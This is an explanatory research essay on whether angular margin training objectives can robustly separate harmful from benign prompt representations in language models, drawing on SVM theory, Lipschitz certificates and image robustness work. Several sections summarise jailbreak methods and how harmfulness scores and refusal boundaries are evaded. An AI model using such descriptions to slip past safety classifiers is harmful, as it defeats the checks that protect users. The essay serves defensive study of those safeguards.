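# Whether angular margin objectives can give robust separation of harmful representations

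## The question and the two kinds of margin

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, and the lists for harmful requests differ noticeably from the lists for harmless ones. If you plot a few hundred of each as points, they usually form two clusters. Some researchers try to make models safer by training them so that the clusters sit further apart. One way to do this is with angular margin losses, a family of training objectives from face recognition. These losses penalise an example, even a correctly classified one, until its angle to the direction of its own class is smaller than its angle to any other class direction by a set amount. The question is whether the resulting gap holds up when someone deliberately searches for inputs that cross it.

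In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an openly available model from Meta, on 10,000 harmful and 10,000 benign examples. Their triplet loss, which is related to angular margin losses, penalises the model unless each example is closer to a similar example than to a dissimilar one by at least a set margin. Training pulled the harmful examples towards a common centre and pushed the benign ones away from it. If an attacker plainly asks for instructions for making a poison, the request lands in the harmful cluster, and the model refuses or produces nonsense. The attacker can then reword the request, wrap it in a story or add odd strings of characters until some version lands among the benign points and the model answers. A wider gap helps only if it also stops these rewordings from landing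 there. Simko and colleagues measured large drops in successful attacks, but they caution that their method is not guaranteed to stop all of them.

### Representations, angles and boundaries

A representation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a network computes internally for an input. Papers also call it a hidden state, an activation, a feature or an embedding. A language model computes a new vector at each layer for every word or piece of a word, so a single prompt has many representations. Researchers often pick one layer and read the vector at the last position of the prompt. A vector of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point, with a length and a direction.

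Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. To compute it, one multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two lengths. This gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) gives two reasons for preferring angles to ordinary distances inside a language model. The first is the widely held view that a vector's direction represents a concept and its length represents only the concept's intensity. The second is that vectors in standard designs grow longer from layer to layer, which makes distances harder to compare.

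Harmful and ordinary prompts can be quite far apart in angle before anyone trains a model to separate them that way. Llorente-Saguer measured angles from the direction along which 200 safe prompts vary most. In the chat version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, ordinary prompts were at about 67 degrees on average and harmful ones at about 103. In Qwen2.5-0.5B the order was reversed, with harmful prompts at about 75 degrees and ordinary ones at about 101.

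The simplest boundary between two clusters is flat, which means a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in more. A linear classifier draws one by multiplying each entry of the representation by a learned weight, adding up the results, and calling the input harmful if the total passes a threshold. The weights form a vector perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the harmful side. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), these classifiers were right 76% of the time in shallow layers and up to 93% in later ones.

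A shift in the right direction is enough to move a representation across a flat boundary, and the shift need not come from an attacker. *Steering Externalities* (2026) examines developers who add a fixed vector to a model's representations for innocent reasons, such as making it more compliant or having it answer in a particular data format. Both vectors shifted harmful prompts towards the harmless region, and the compliance vector moved a substantial fraction of them across the boundary.

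### Two places to measure a margin

A margin is a distance to the boundary, and one can measure it at either end of the network.

- The **feature margin** is how far a representation lies from the decision boundary, measured in the space of representations, as a distance or an angle.
- The **input margin** is the size of the smallest change to the input that changes the decision.

*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) defines both the input margin and the feature margin for image classifiers. The feature margin can be calculated with a short formula after a single pass through the network. The exact input margin of a deep network generally can't be computed, so researchers run an attack and record the smallest successful change it finds, which can overestimate the true margin but never underestimate it. Using the feature margin in place of the input margin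 would save a lot of computation, if it proved a reliable substitute.

Increasing the feature margin often doesn't increase the input margin, because the network can stretch the distances between inputs. Suppose a toy network takes one number as input and returns an arrow whose angle, in degrees, is 1,000 times that number. A benign input of 0 gives an arrow at 0 degrees, a harmful input of 0.09 gives one at 90, and the boundary is halfway between, at 45. Each arrow has a feature margin of 45 degrees, and each input has an input margin of 0.045, the change needed to reach the boundary. If training then spreads the classes by raising the multiplier to 2,000, the arrows move to 0 and 180 degrees and the boundary moves to 90. This doubles the feature margin but leaves the input margin at 0.045.

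An angular margin loss depends only on the angles, so this kind of stretching lowers it as much as any other change that produces the same angles. The opposite mismatch also occurs. If a network's representations barely change when its input changes, they can all lie close to the boundary even though an attacker would have to change the input enormously to cross it. An inequality relates the two margins through the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs.

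In real networks, a very small change to the input can move its representation a long way. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) paired a source image with an unrelated guide image. They changed each pixel value of the source by at most 10 steps out of 255, searching for an image whose representation was as close as possible to the guide's. People could see almost no difference between the result and the source. Over 100 random pairs, the network never gave the altered image the source's class, and in 95 cases it gave the guide's. The altered images' representations lay among those of natural images of the guide's class, and were often the guide's nearest neighbour. A large distance between representations therefore doesn't imply a large distance between inputs. These networks were trained without a margin loss, so the experiment doesn't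 show whether a wider gap between representations would have made the search harder.

### Attacks and how researchers score them

The altered pictures are adversarial inputs, which someone has searched for because they make a model err. An adversarial input that draws harmful output from a language model is called a jailbreak. The change to the original is the perturbation, and the perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers built to resist adversarial inputs, uses a budget of 8/255 in its best-known test, which means that every colour value of every pixel may change by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255.

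Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the terminology of the US standards agency NIST, gives the usual definitions. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and can at most send queries and read the replies. An adaptive attack is a test attack designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Vassilev and colleagues want every new defence tested against strong adaptive attacks, because researchers have repeatedly published defences that passed weak tests and then failed stronger ones.

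Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Checking every allowed perturbation is computationally infeasible, so this figure is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation, and a better attack may lower it. The leading entry in an early snapshot of the *RobustBench* ranking classified 92.2% of ordinary test images correctly and 66.6% under attack, on a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Such entries rely on adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial inputs generated afresh against its current version. The two margins also agree best under adversarial training. In most of the adversarially trained classifiers that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, inputs with a larger feature margin tended to have a larger input margin too.

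For language models, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. This rate depends on how success is judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time if any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted, and 2.7% if a second model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the answers that counted as successes under the first criterion only translated the request back into English.

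The number of attempts also matters. Many studies count a request as broken if any attempt works, and an attack with a 1% chance per attempt has roughly a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 independent attempts. Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 undisguised harmful requests, 100 times each. By the stricter judge, half of the requests got at least one harmful answer, though some of the outputs were incoherent or off topic. Each prompt's representation was the same all 100 times, so no boundary in the space of prompt representations could have separated the refusals from the harmful answers to the same request.

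### What "robust separation" could mean

The weakest reading is that the gap holds on new data of the same kind. Researchers commonly report this as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher harmfulness score than a randomly chosen benign one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Llorente-Saguer got 0.95 for the Qwen3.5 chat model, using 520 harmful prompts from a standard collection and 520 ordinary ones. The harmful cluster was suspiciously tight, spreading less than two degrees. The most likely explanation offered is that the prompts in that collection share a template.

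A stronger reading is that the gap holds on a different kind of data, and here results depend heavily on the data chosen. The same angle score perfectly separated harmful prompts from harmless prompts that sound aggressive. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes a score built from how a model's uncertainty changes across layers, and its separation shrank when the benign prompts came from a benchmark that deliberately uses borderline wording. One of those prompts asks for an email that gets a user to give up login credentials, so it is hard to fault the score for failing to separate that prompt from harmful ones.

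On the strongest reading, the gap holds against a search for the worst case, whereas the other two readings are both averages. Croce and colleagues make the same distinction for images, averaging accuracy over naturally occurring corruptions, where no attacker is trying to change the decision, and using attacks to measure the worst case. An attacker needs only one prompt that gets through, and there can be thousands even when the AUROC is 0.95. Llorente-Saguer calls prompts crafted to lower the score the most important open safety question about the method, and says their effect is entirely untested.

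An average can also hide which prompts end up on the wrong side. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a harmfulness score on a model's attention patterns and tested it on 100 harmful requests, first plain and then wrapped in jailbreak templates. With the templates, the AUROC against benign prompts fell from 0.936 to a still respectable 0.803, while the number of requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 5 to 27. The score tended to rank those 27 as less harmful than the 73 that failed, and a filter set to block about 5% of benign prompts let 23 of the 27 through. Nobody had optimised the templates against this score, so an attack that was optimised against it should do at least as well.

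### Image perturbations and jailbreaks

Most of the evidence about margins under attack comes from images, where there is a natural way to measure the size of an attack. An attack has to leave the picture essentially the same, because turning a photograph of a cat into one of a dog would change the right answer too. A cap on pixel changes makes this requirement precise enough for different groups to compare defences.

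Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a jailbreak has no original prompt that the attacker must stay close to, because a harmful answer is a failure whatever the prompt looked like. Attackers use role-play, persuasion, gibberish suffixes or very long prompts, and the result may share hardly a word with the plain request. "Harmful" also has no formal definition, whereas it is clear when a classifier has mislabelled a picture of a cat.

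The input margin of a prompt therefore has no definite value, because "the smallest change" depends on how change is measured. Counting edited words is a poor measure, since a one-word edit can reverse a request that a full paraphrase would preserve. Simko and colleagues also tested attacks on the vectors into which a model first converts its words, where distances can be measured. But their attacker added freely chosen vectors to the prompt with no distance limit, and someone typing into a chat window can't add vectors at all. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes measuring the attacker's effort instead, as the total computation an attack uses. Two models that both break every time may differ tenfold on this measure. That difference is useful to know, but it reflects the computation needed to find a bad prompt, which can fall when someone invents a better search method.

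Image results therefore apply to language models only by analogy. A defence that fails within 8/255 has failed against a tightly limited attacker, which is a bad sign for similar defences against attackers without that limit. Success within 8/255 is much weaker evidence that a similar defence would hold. Language models are harder to attack in one respect. Pixel values vary smoothly, so an attacker can calculate which small changes help most, but text is discrete, and according to Rando and colleagues, automated search over prompts is often close to random search. In 2025 the best jailbreaks still often came from human experts. This difficulty also makes tests of language models less reliable, because an automated attack may fail only because its search was poor.

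## Support vector machines: a margin that is robustness

For a linear classifier that works directly on the raw input, the feature margin and the input margin are the same. The distance from the input to the boundary is the size of the smallest change that flips the decision, and it can be computed with a short formula. Support vector machines (SVMs), a family of classifiers from the early 1990s, choose the boundary that makes this distance as large as possible.

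### The distance to a flat boundary

The classifier gives an input vector x the score w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and w·x is the sum of the entry-by-entry products. It labels the input +1 (harmful, say) if the score is positive and −1 if the score is negative. The boundary is where the score is 0.

If an attacker changes x to x + δ, the score changes by w·δ, whatever x was. This equals the length of w times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. A step of a given length therefore lowers the score most when it points directly against w, and then each unit of distance lowers it by ‖w‖, the length of w. The score reaches zero after a distance of

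|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

and no shorter change can get there.

If w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (2, 1), the score is 3×2 + 4×1 = 10 and the length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the margin is 2. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (Wu and Yu, 2019) also gives a formula for the nearest point on the boundary, which here is (0.8, −0.6). An attacker can change the classification only by moving the input more than 2, and a move of 2.1 towards that point is enough. We can calculate this without running an attack, unlike with a deep network.

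### Other ways of measuring change

The figure of 2 applies when the attacker's budget limits Euclidean distance. For images, the budget usually caps the change to each pixel value instead. If each coordinate can change by at most ε, the best attack on the same classifier lowers both coordinates by ε, which lowers the score by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. The score reaches zero when ε is 10/7, or about 1.43.

A norm measures the size of a vector, and each norm has a dual norm. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) defines the dual norm of the weights w as the largest value w·δ can take when δ has size at most 1. An attacker who can change the input by a vector of size at most ε can therefore lower the score by up to ε times the dual norm of w. In both cases, then, the margin is the size of the score divided by the dual norm of w.

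| Measure of change | Dual norm of w = (3, 4) | Margin of x = (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 10/5 = 2 |
| Largest change to any one coordinate | 3 + 4 = 7 | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 |
| Sum of the changes to all coordinates | 4, the largest weight | 10/4 = 2.5 |

With more than two classes, each class has its own weights, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) show in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that the same division works for each rival class, with the gap between the two scores divided by the norm of the difference between the two sets of weights. The margin is the smallest of these results.

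Without a bias term, classifiers with weights (3, 4) and (1, 0) both give the point (2, 1) a Euclidean margin of 2, but when the change to each coordinate is capped, their margins are 1.43 and 2. The gap between the two measures can grow with the number of coordinates. If all the weights are equal, the margin under a cap on each coordinate is the Euclidean margin divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so the divisor is about 55, and changes to each pixel that are too small to notice can cross a large Euclidean margin. Prompts have no agreed measure of change, so the denominator in the margin formula is undefined for them.

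### Choosing the widest margin

If one hyperplane separates the two classes in the training data, usually infinitely many do. The SVM picks the one farthest from its nearest training point. Label each training point x with y = +1 or y = −1, so that y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right. Doubling w and b doesn't move the boundary, so we can fix the scale by making w·x + b equal 1 or −1 at the nearest point. That point's distance from the boundary is then 1/‖w‖, so the shortest w gives the widest margin. The hard-margin SVM therefore minimises ‖w‖² while keeping y(w·x + b) at 1 or more for every training point, as set out in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen, 2020). If (2, 1) were the nearest point in the example, the rescaled weights would be (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5, and the margin would again be 1/0.5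 = 2.

Faghri and colleagues restate an older result that, for separable data, the linear classifier that tolerates the largest perturbation of every training point also has the widest margin and the smallest weights in the dual norm. This is true for every norm, but different norms may give different classifiers. The training algorithm can determine which of these classifiers is learned, even if no one intends it and no adversarial inputs are used. With a suitable loss and step size, ordinary gradient descent approaches the classifier that is most robust in Euclidean distance. Coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, approaches the one that is most robust to perturbations capped in each coordinate.

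"Most robust" here refers to the training points nearest the boundary, and widening their margin can bring the other points closer to it. Wu and Yu trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones, which it did without error on the training images. As training went on, the smallest margin rose towards the SVM's value, but the average margin fell on both training and test images. The changes needed to make the classifier mislabel a typical image gradually became imperceptible. Wu and Yu don't think increasing the smallest margin always conflicts with increasing the average, since it needn't on very symmetric data, but they found the same tension in deep networks.

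*Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) shows that, for separable classes of equal size, maximising the average margin gives a boundary perpendicular to the line between the two class averages. Points far from the boundary influence its direction as much as points close to it, so the boundary can pass very near some points. Robust accuracy depends on how many inputs have a margin larger than the perturbation budget, so a higher average often helps. But an attacker who needs only one harmful answer can start from whichever request lies closest to the boundary, so the smallest margin matters more against that attacker.

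### Regularised training as training against an adversary

Real classes often overlap, so no hyperplane classifies every training point correctly. The soft-margin SVM gives each point a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)). The loss is zero if the point is on the correct side and its score, w·x + b, has magnitude at least 1. Otherwise, the loss grows linearly as the score moves in the wrong direction. Training minimises the total hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights. This is called regularisation, and its usual justification is that it keeps the classifier simple.

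Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the penalty also has an exact interpretation as an attack. Their theorem compares two ways to choose w and b:

- **Regularised training** minimises the total hinge loss on the training points plus c‖w‖, where c sets the strength of the penalty.
- **Robust training** minimises the total hinge loss after an adversary has moved the training points to make that total as large as possible. The lengths of all the adversary's moves together may add up to at most c.

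If no hyperplane separates the training data, the two quantities are equal for every choice of w and b, so both methods have the same solutions. The theorem also holds for other norms if the norm that measures the moves is the dual of the norm in the penalty.

The proof depends on how the adversary divides its budget among the points. Moving a point by a distance d raises its hinge loss by at most d‖w‖, so a total budget of c can add at most c‖w‖. The adversary reaches this maximum by using the whole budget on one misclassified point, whose loss rises from the first step. With weights (3, 4) and a budget of 0.5, the maximum is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. A misclassified point always exists when the data are not separable, but may not exist when they are. For example, if the point (2, 1) has label +1, its score is 10, and a move of 0.5 lowers the score to 7.5 at worst. The hinge loss stays at zero, so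 the penalty of 2.5 overstates the loss the adversary can add.

The shared budget is a more serious limitation for security. In the theorem, one budget covers the whole training set, whereas someone attacking a deployed classifier can use a full budget on every input. If each of 10,000 training points had its own budget of c, the total would be 10,000 times as large. Xu and colleagues consider budgets for each point too conservative because they mainly have noise in mind, and noise rarely pushes every example in its worst direction at once, as an attacker does.

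For a linear classifier, training against the stronger adversary, which has a budget of ε for each point, changes the hinge loss to max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖), again with the dual norm if the budget isn't Euclidean. This objective differs from the SVM's because the attack term ε‖w‖ is inside each point's loss. The theorem therefore shows that ordinary SVM training protects against a limited total disturbance of its training data. Finding how much disturbance a particular new input can withstand still requires computing its distance to the boundary.

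### What margin bounds promise

Margins also appear in a much older kind of guarantee, which concerns new data and involves no attacker. These generalisation bounds explain why an SVM can do well on examples it has never seen, even when the vectors have a huge number of dimensions. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2026), in *Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM*, prove one for the hard-margin SVM without the constant b. Except with probability δ, a classifier that separates its training data satisfies

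error ≤ (648/m) × (r²/γ² + ln(1/δ)).

Here m is the number of training examples, which must be independent draws from a single distribution. r is the length of the longest training vector, and γ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. The small probability δ allows for an unlucky training sample. The error is the probability that the classifier misclassifies a new example from the same distribution.

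With a million examples, r = 10γ and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 6.8%. Doubling the margin lowers it to about 1.9%. The bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Grønlund and colleagues trace bounds with the same ratio r²/γ² back to Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor, and show that no learning algorithm can improve on this dependence by much on every distribution. A wide margin is therefore a good reason to expect accuracy on ordinary data.

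The bound doesn't measure robustness to an adversary, because robustness depends on the size of the margin relative to the attacker's budget, and the bound doesn't include that budget. Suppose that all harmful inputs lie at +1 on a line and all benign ones at −1, with the boundary at 0, so that r and γ are both 1. An attacker with a budget of 0.01 can never succeed. If we scale the inputs down a thousandfold, to +0.001 and −0.001, the same attacker succeeds every time, but the bound is unchanged because r/γ is still 1.

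Like the AUROC, the error in the bound is an average. If one prompt in ten million is a jailbreak, a classifier can misclassify every jailbreak and add only 0.00001 percentage points to its error.

### What a kernel changes

Many tasks have no useful flat boundary in the raw inputs. A kernel SVM maps each input x to a vector Φ(x) in a feature space, usually with many more dimensions, and looks for the widest margin there. It never has to compute Φ(x), because training and prediction need only the dot products Φ(x)·Φ(x′), which the kernel k(x, x′) gives directly. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−s‖x − x′‖²), equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, with s controlling how quickly. Its feature space has infinitely many dimensions.

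The margin of a kernel SVM is a distance in feature space. The generalisation bounds still apply, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes for a textbook version. Xu and colleagues' theorem also carries over, but its adversary now moves points in feature space, where most positions don't correspond to any input. With a Gaussian kernel, the training data are always separable in feature space, so the penalty gives only an upper limit on the damage the adversary can do.

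The size of the input change that a feature margin protects against depends on the kernel. The squared distance between Φ(x) and Φ(x′) is k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′), which for the Gaussian kernel is 2 − 2exp(−s‖x − x′‖²). If an input has a feature margin of 0.5 and s = 1, an attacker has to change the input by at least 0.37 to cross the boundary. If s = 100, the same margin guarantees only 0.037. These figures are lower bounds, and the attacker may need a much larger change, because the nearest boundary point in feature space may not correspond to any input. Hein and Andriushchenko derive another lower bound for Gaussian kernels, from the steepest slope of the score gap near the input, and describe it as not very tight.

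For some kernels, the feature margin guarantees nothing. Xu and colleagues give the example of a kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 otherwise. Any two different inputs are then √2 apart in feature space, however similar they are, and an SVM can separate any training set of distinct points with a positive margin. But even a tiny change to a training point produces an input outside the training set, and all such inputs get the same score, b, so at least one of the two classes has no protection. The generalisation bound is also uninformative, because an error rate can never exceed 1 and the bound exceeds 648. This is because, without the constant b, the margin on m training points is 1/√m, so r²/γ² equals m.

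Kernels in practical use are much smoother than this, and attacks on them have given mixed results. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites Wang's finding that SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust. In its own experiments, well-tuned kernel SVMs withstood attacks on simple image datasets better than neural networks without adversarial training. A wide feature margin doesn't seem to fully explain this. When attacks could change each pixel value by up to 40 out of 255 in images of handwritten Japanese characters, a Gaussian SVM kept 16.2% accuracy. Kernel logistic regression, which used the same type of kernel with a different loss, kept 73.4%, although it was generally less accurate on unaltered images. The researchers tuned each model separately, so the loss may not account for the whole gap.

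Yadav and colleagues also found that narrower kernels, which correspond to a larger s, tended to be more robust. Retraining with a narrower kernel changes both the margin and the boundary, so this trend can be the reverse of the one in the calculation above, which held the feature margin fixed. They used attacks that other researchers had developed for neural networks, and they acknowledge that these might overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, though they think this unlikely.

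A kernel is a fixed, explicit function, so we can calculate how it changes distances. In a deep network, the layers before the final classifier serve as Φ, and training changes them along with the boundary.

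## Deep networks: when a feature margin carries over to inputs

Let Φ(x) be the representation that a deep network computes for an input x just before its final linear classifier, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of Φ. By definition, changing the input from x to x′ moves the representation by at most L times the length of the change:

‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖x′ − x‖.

Suppose x has a feature margin of m. If the network classifies x′ differently, Φ(x′) is on or beyond the boundary, so it is at least m away from Φ(x). The change to the input must then have a length of at least m/L, which gives

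input margin ≥ feature margin / L.

Wu and Yu point out that if L is 1, the feature margin is itself a guaranteed input margin. For any other network, the guarantee also depends on L, so widening the feature margin by stretching distances doesn't improve the guarantee. The inequality also doesn't ensure that inputs with larger feature margins are harder to attack. Ngnawé and colleagues note that the reverse can happen even when L is small.

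### The widest possible angle

Suppose a harmful input is the number 0.01 and a benign one is −0.01. A toy network maps each input x to a point on the unit circle at an angle of 50πx radians, clipped to between −π/2 and π/2. The harmful input lands at π/2 and the benign one at −π/2, with the boundary at angle 0. The classes are 180 degrees apart, the largest possible angle between two directions, so an angular margin loss cannot separate them further. Yet changing either input by only 0.01 can move it to the boundary. The inequality gives exactly this distance, because the angle changes by 50π radians per unit of input, and π/2 divided by 50π is 0.01.

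The input margin is small here because the two inputs are only 0.02 apart, so no boundary between them could be more than 0.01 from both. But a badly placed boundary can also produce the same angles with a small margin. If the inputs are +1 and −1, a gentle slope with the boundary at 0 gives each of them an input margin of 1. A steep slope with the boundary at 0.99 produces the same two angles but leaves the harmful input, at +1, with a margin of 0.01.

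| Inputs | Angle, limited to ±π/2 | L (radians per unit) | Angle between classes | Input margin of the harmful input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.01 | 50πx | 157 | 180° | 0.01 |
| ±1 | (π/2)x | 1.57 | 180° | 1 |
| ±1 | 50π(x − 0.99) | 157 | 180° | 0.01 |

An angular margin loss has the same value in all three rows.

### Estimating L

A deep network applies its layers one after another, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on L. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. Most networks also use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and can't increase distances. The product is easy to compute but often far higher than L, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same vector by their largest factors.

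With an upper bound on L, we can calculate a certificate, a radius within which no change to the input can alter the decision. It is convenient here to let L cover the whole network, from the input to the class scores. For Euclidean distance, the certificate is

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L).

The √2 is there because a change to the input can lower one score while raising the other. If the vector of scores moves a distance of at most r, the gap between the top two shrinks by at most √2 × r. With top scores of 5 and 2 and L = 1, the certified radius is 3/√2, or about 2.12. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for other norms too. For example, 2 replaces √2 when distance is measured by the largest change to any coordinate.

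In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) measured how loose this guarantee is for a small image classifier with ordinary training. Their bound on L was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find in the network. The median certified radius was 0.012, which covers a change of one step out of 255 in a handful of pixels. An attack found adversarial perturbations with a median size of 0.97, about 80 times as large. The true input margins lay between the certified radii and the sizes of these perturbations, so the certificate was valid but not very informative.

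Brau and colleagues also stress that a certificate shows only that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If a classifier labels a jailbreak as benign, the certificate guarantees that the classifier will also mislabel every sufficiently similar jailbreak.

### Training both terms at once

Tsuzuku and colleagues then changed the training to produce useful certificates. Their method adds √2 × c × L to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss, where c is a chosen target radius. The right class must therefore lead by √2 × c × L, which is exactly the lead that certifies a radius of c. Doubling all the scores no longer helps, because it also doubles L and therefore the required lead. An angular margin loss also puts the right class at a disadvantage, but by a fixed amount that doesn't depend on how much the network stretches its inputs.

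On the small classifier, this lowered the bound on L to about 1.4 times the steepest slope found, and the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. Half of the images therefore had a certified radius of at least 1.02, which is slightly larger than the typical successful attack on the ordinary network.

The results were weaker on a 16-layer network trained to recognize house numbers in photographs. Under an attack with perturbations of length 0.5, accuracy was 55.1%, compared with 21.0% for ordinary training, while accuracy on unaltered images was about two percentage points lower. But the median certified radius was only about 0.029. The 55.1% was measured against a single attack without random restarts, whereas the certified radius holds against any attack. With a slightly modified network and a target radius of 0.1, the median certified radius rose above 0.08, but accuracy on unaltered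 images fell to 86%. If the target c is extremely large, the best solution is a network that produces the same output for every input.

Wu and Yu control the two terms separately, with what they call an average margin regulariser. Their network minimises

training loss − λ × (total feature margin) + β × (sum over layers of ‖WWᵀ − I‖²).

The second term rewards the feature margin of each correctly classified example up to a cap, so a few easy examples can't dominate. In the third term, W is the weight matrix of a layer and I is the identity matrix. This term is zero when the rows of W are perpendicular and have length 1. Such a matrix never stretches a vector. λ and β set the strength of the two terms.

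Wu and Yu compared this with standard training and with the Lipschitz penalty alone. The results below are for robust accuracy in a fully connected network at the largest perturbations they tried.

| Training | Handwritten digits, perturbation of 2.0 | Small photographs, perturbation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.1% | 10.0% |
| Lipschitz penalty only | 34.1% | 32.6% |
| Lipschitz penalty and feature margin | 38.4% | 35.7% |

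Most of the improvement came from limiting the Lipschitz constant, and the feature margin added three or four points. Wu and Yu nevertheless conclude that controlling the Lipschitz constant may not be enough without also raising the average margin. The fully connected results probably deserve more weight than those from a convolutional network on the digits, which seem to support Wu and Yu more strongly, with 27.0% accuracy for the penalty alone and 97.3% for both terms. With standard training and no defence, the same convolutional network kept 87.5%, and its accuracy hardly fell as the perturbations doubled from 1.0 to 2.0. That pattern usually means that the attack is failing to find adversarial inputs that exist.

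On the small photographs, the regulariser did slightly better than adversarial training at a perturbation of 0.4 (50.0% against 47.0%) and slightly worse at 0.2 (57.9% against 61.8%). Training with it took about as long as standard training. It doesn't provide a certificate by itself, because the penalty discourages stretching but doesn't prevent it. In convolutional layers, the penalty also acts on the filter reshaped as a matrix, and Tsuzuku and colleagues show that the layer can stretch inputs more than that matrix does.

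### Networks that cannot stretch

A more reliable approach is to build every layer so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, however training changes the weights. The constant of the whole network is then at most 1, and the certificate can be computed from the scores of a single pass. The layers are usually built from orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, including the difference between two inputs, so the product of the layer constants stays close to the true L.

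Researchers score these networks by certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. True robust accuracy is at least this high. Brau and colleagues compare the approach with two other ways to guarantee robustness. Exact verification checks one input and one radius at a time. The problem is NP-complete for common networks, so exact verification quickly becomes impractical as they grow. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions. It works with any classifier, but it needs many passes and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

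Until recently, most Lipschitz networks had 32 million parameters or fewer, and making them larger soon stopped helping. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters. Their training method keeps each weight matrix orthogonal as it is updated, which takes much less compute than rebuilding an orthogonal matrix at every step. They also replaced convolutions, which combine neighbouring parts of an image, with shifts. They proved that, for a single channel with edges that wrap around, a shift with an optional change of sign is the only convolution that preserves all distances.

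LipNeXt achieved the best certified results on standard image benchmarks, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and its accuracy kept improving as the model grew. On ImageNet, which is much harder, it improved certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at a radius of 1. In a 224 by 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 spread evenly over the image alters each value by only about two thirds of a step out of 255.

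Language models are harder to treat this way because they use attention, which combines information from different words by taking a weighted mixture of their vectors. The weights are computed from those same vectors, so a small change to the vectors affects both the weights and what they multiply. The effect can grow without limit as the vectors get longer. Brau and colleagues identify attention as the only standard layer without a finite Lipschitz constant. Hu and colleagues left it out of LipNeXt because there is no straightforward way to control its constant.

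No large language model appears to have a useful certificate of this kind. Even if one did, there would still be no agreed way to measure the distance between prompts, and a jailbreak that rewrites the whole request would probably fall outside any radius that could be certified.

### Ordinary training can maximise the wrong margin

A network without any Lipschitz control could still be robust if ordinary training favoured robust solutions. It does so for linear classifiers on separable data, where gradient descent approaches the widest Euclidean margin. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that a similar tendency can lead to fragile solutions in two-layer networks.

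Each neuron in such a network computes max(0, w·x + b), with its own weights w and constant b. The network multiplies the output of each neuron by another weight v, adds up the results, and classifies the input by the sign of the total. Let θ be the list of all these parameters. Earlier work by other researchers had described where training leads if it uses one of two common losses and infinitesimally small steps. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, the direction of θ approaches a solution of the first-order conditions for this problem:

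minimise ‖θ‖² while keeping y × (network score) at 1 or more for every training example.

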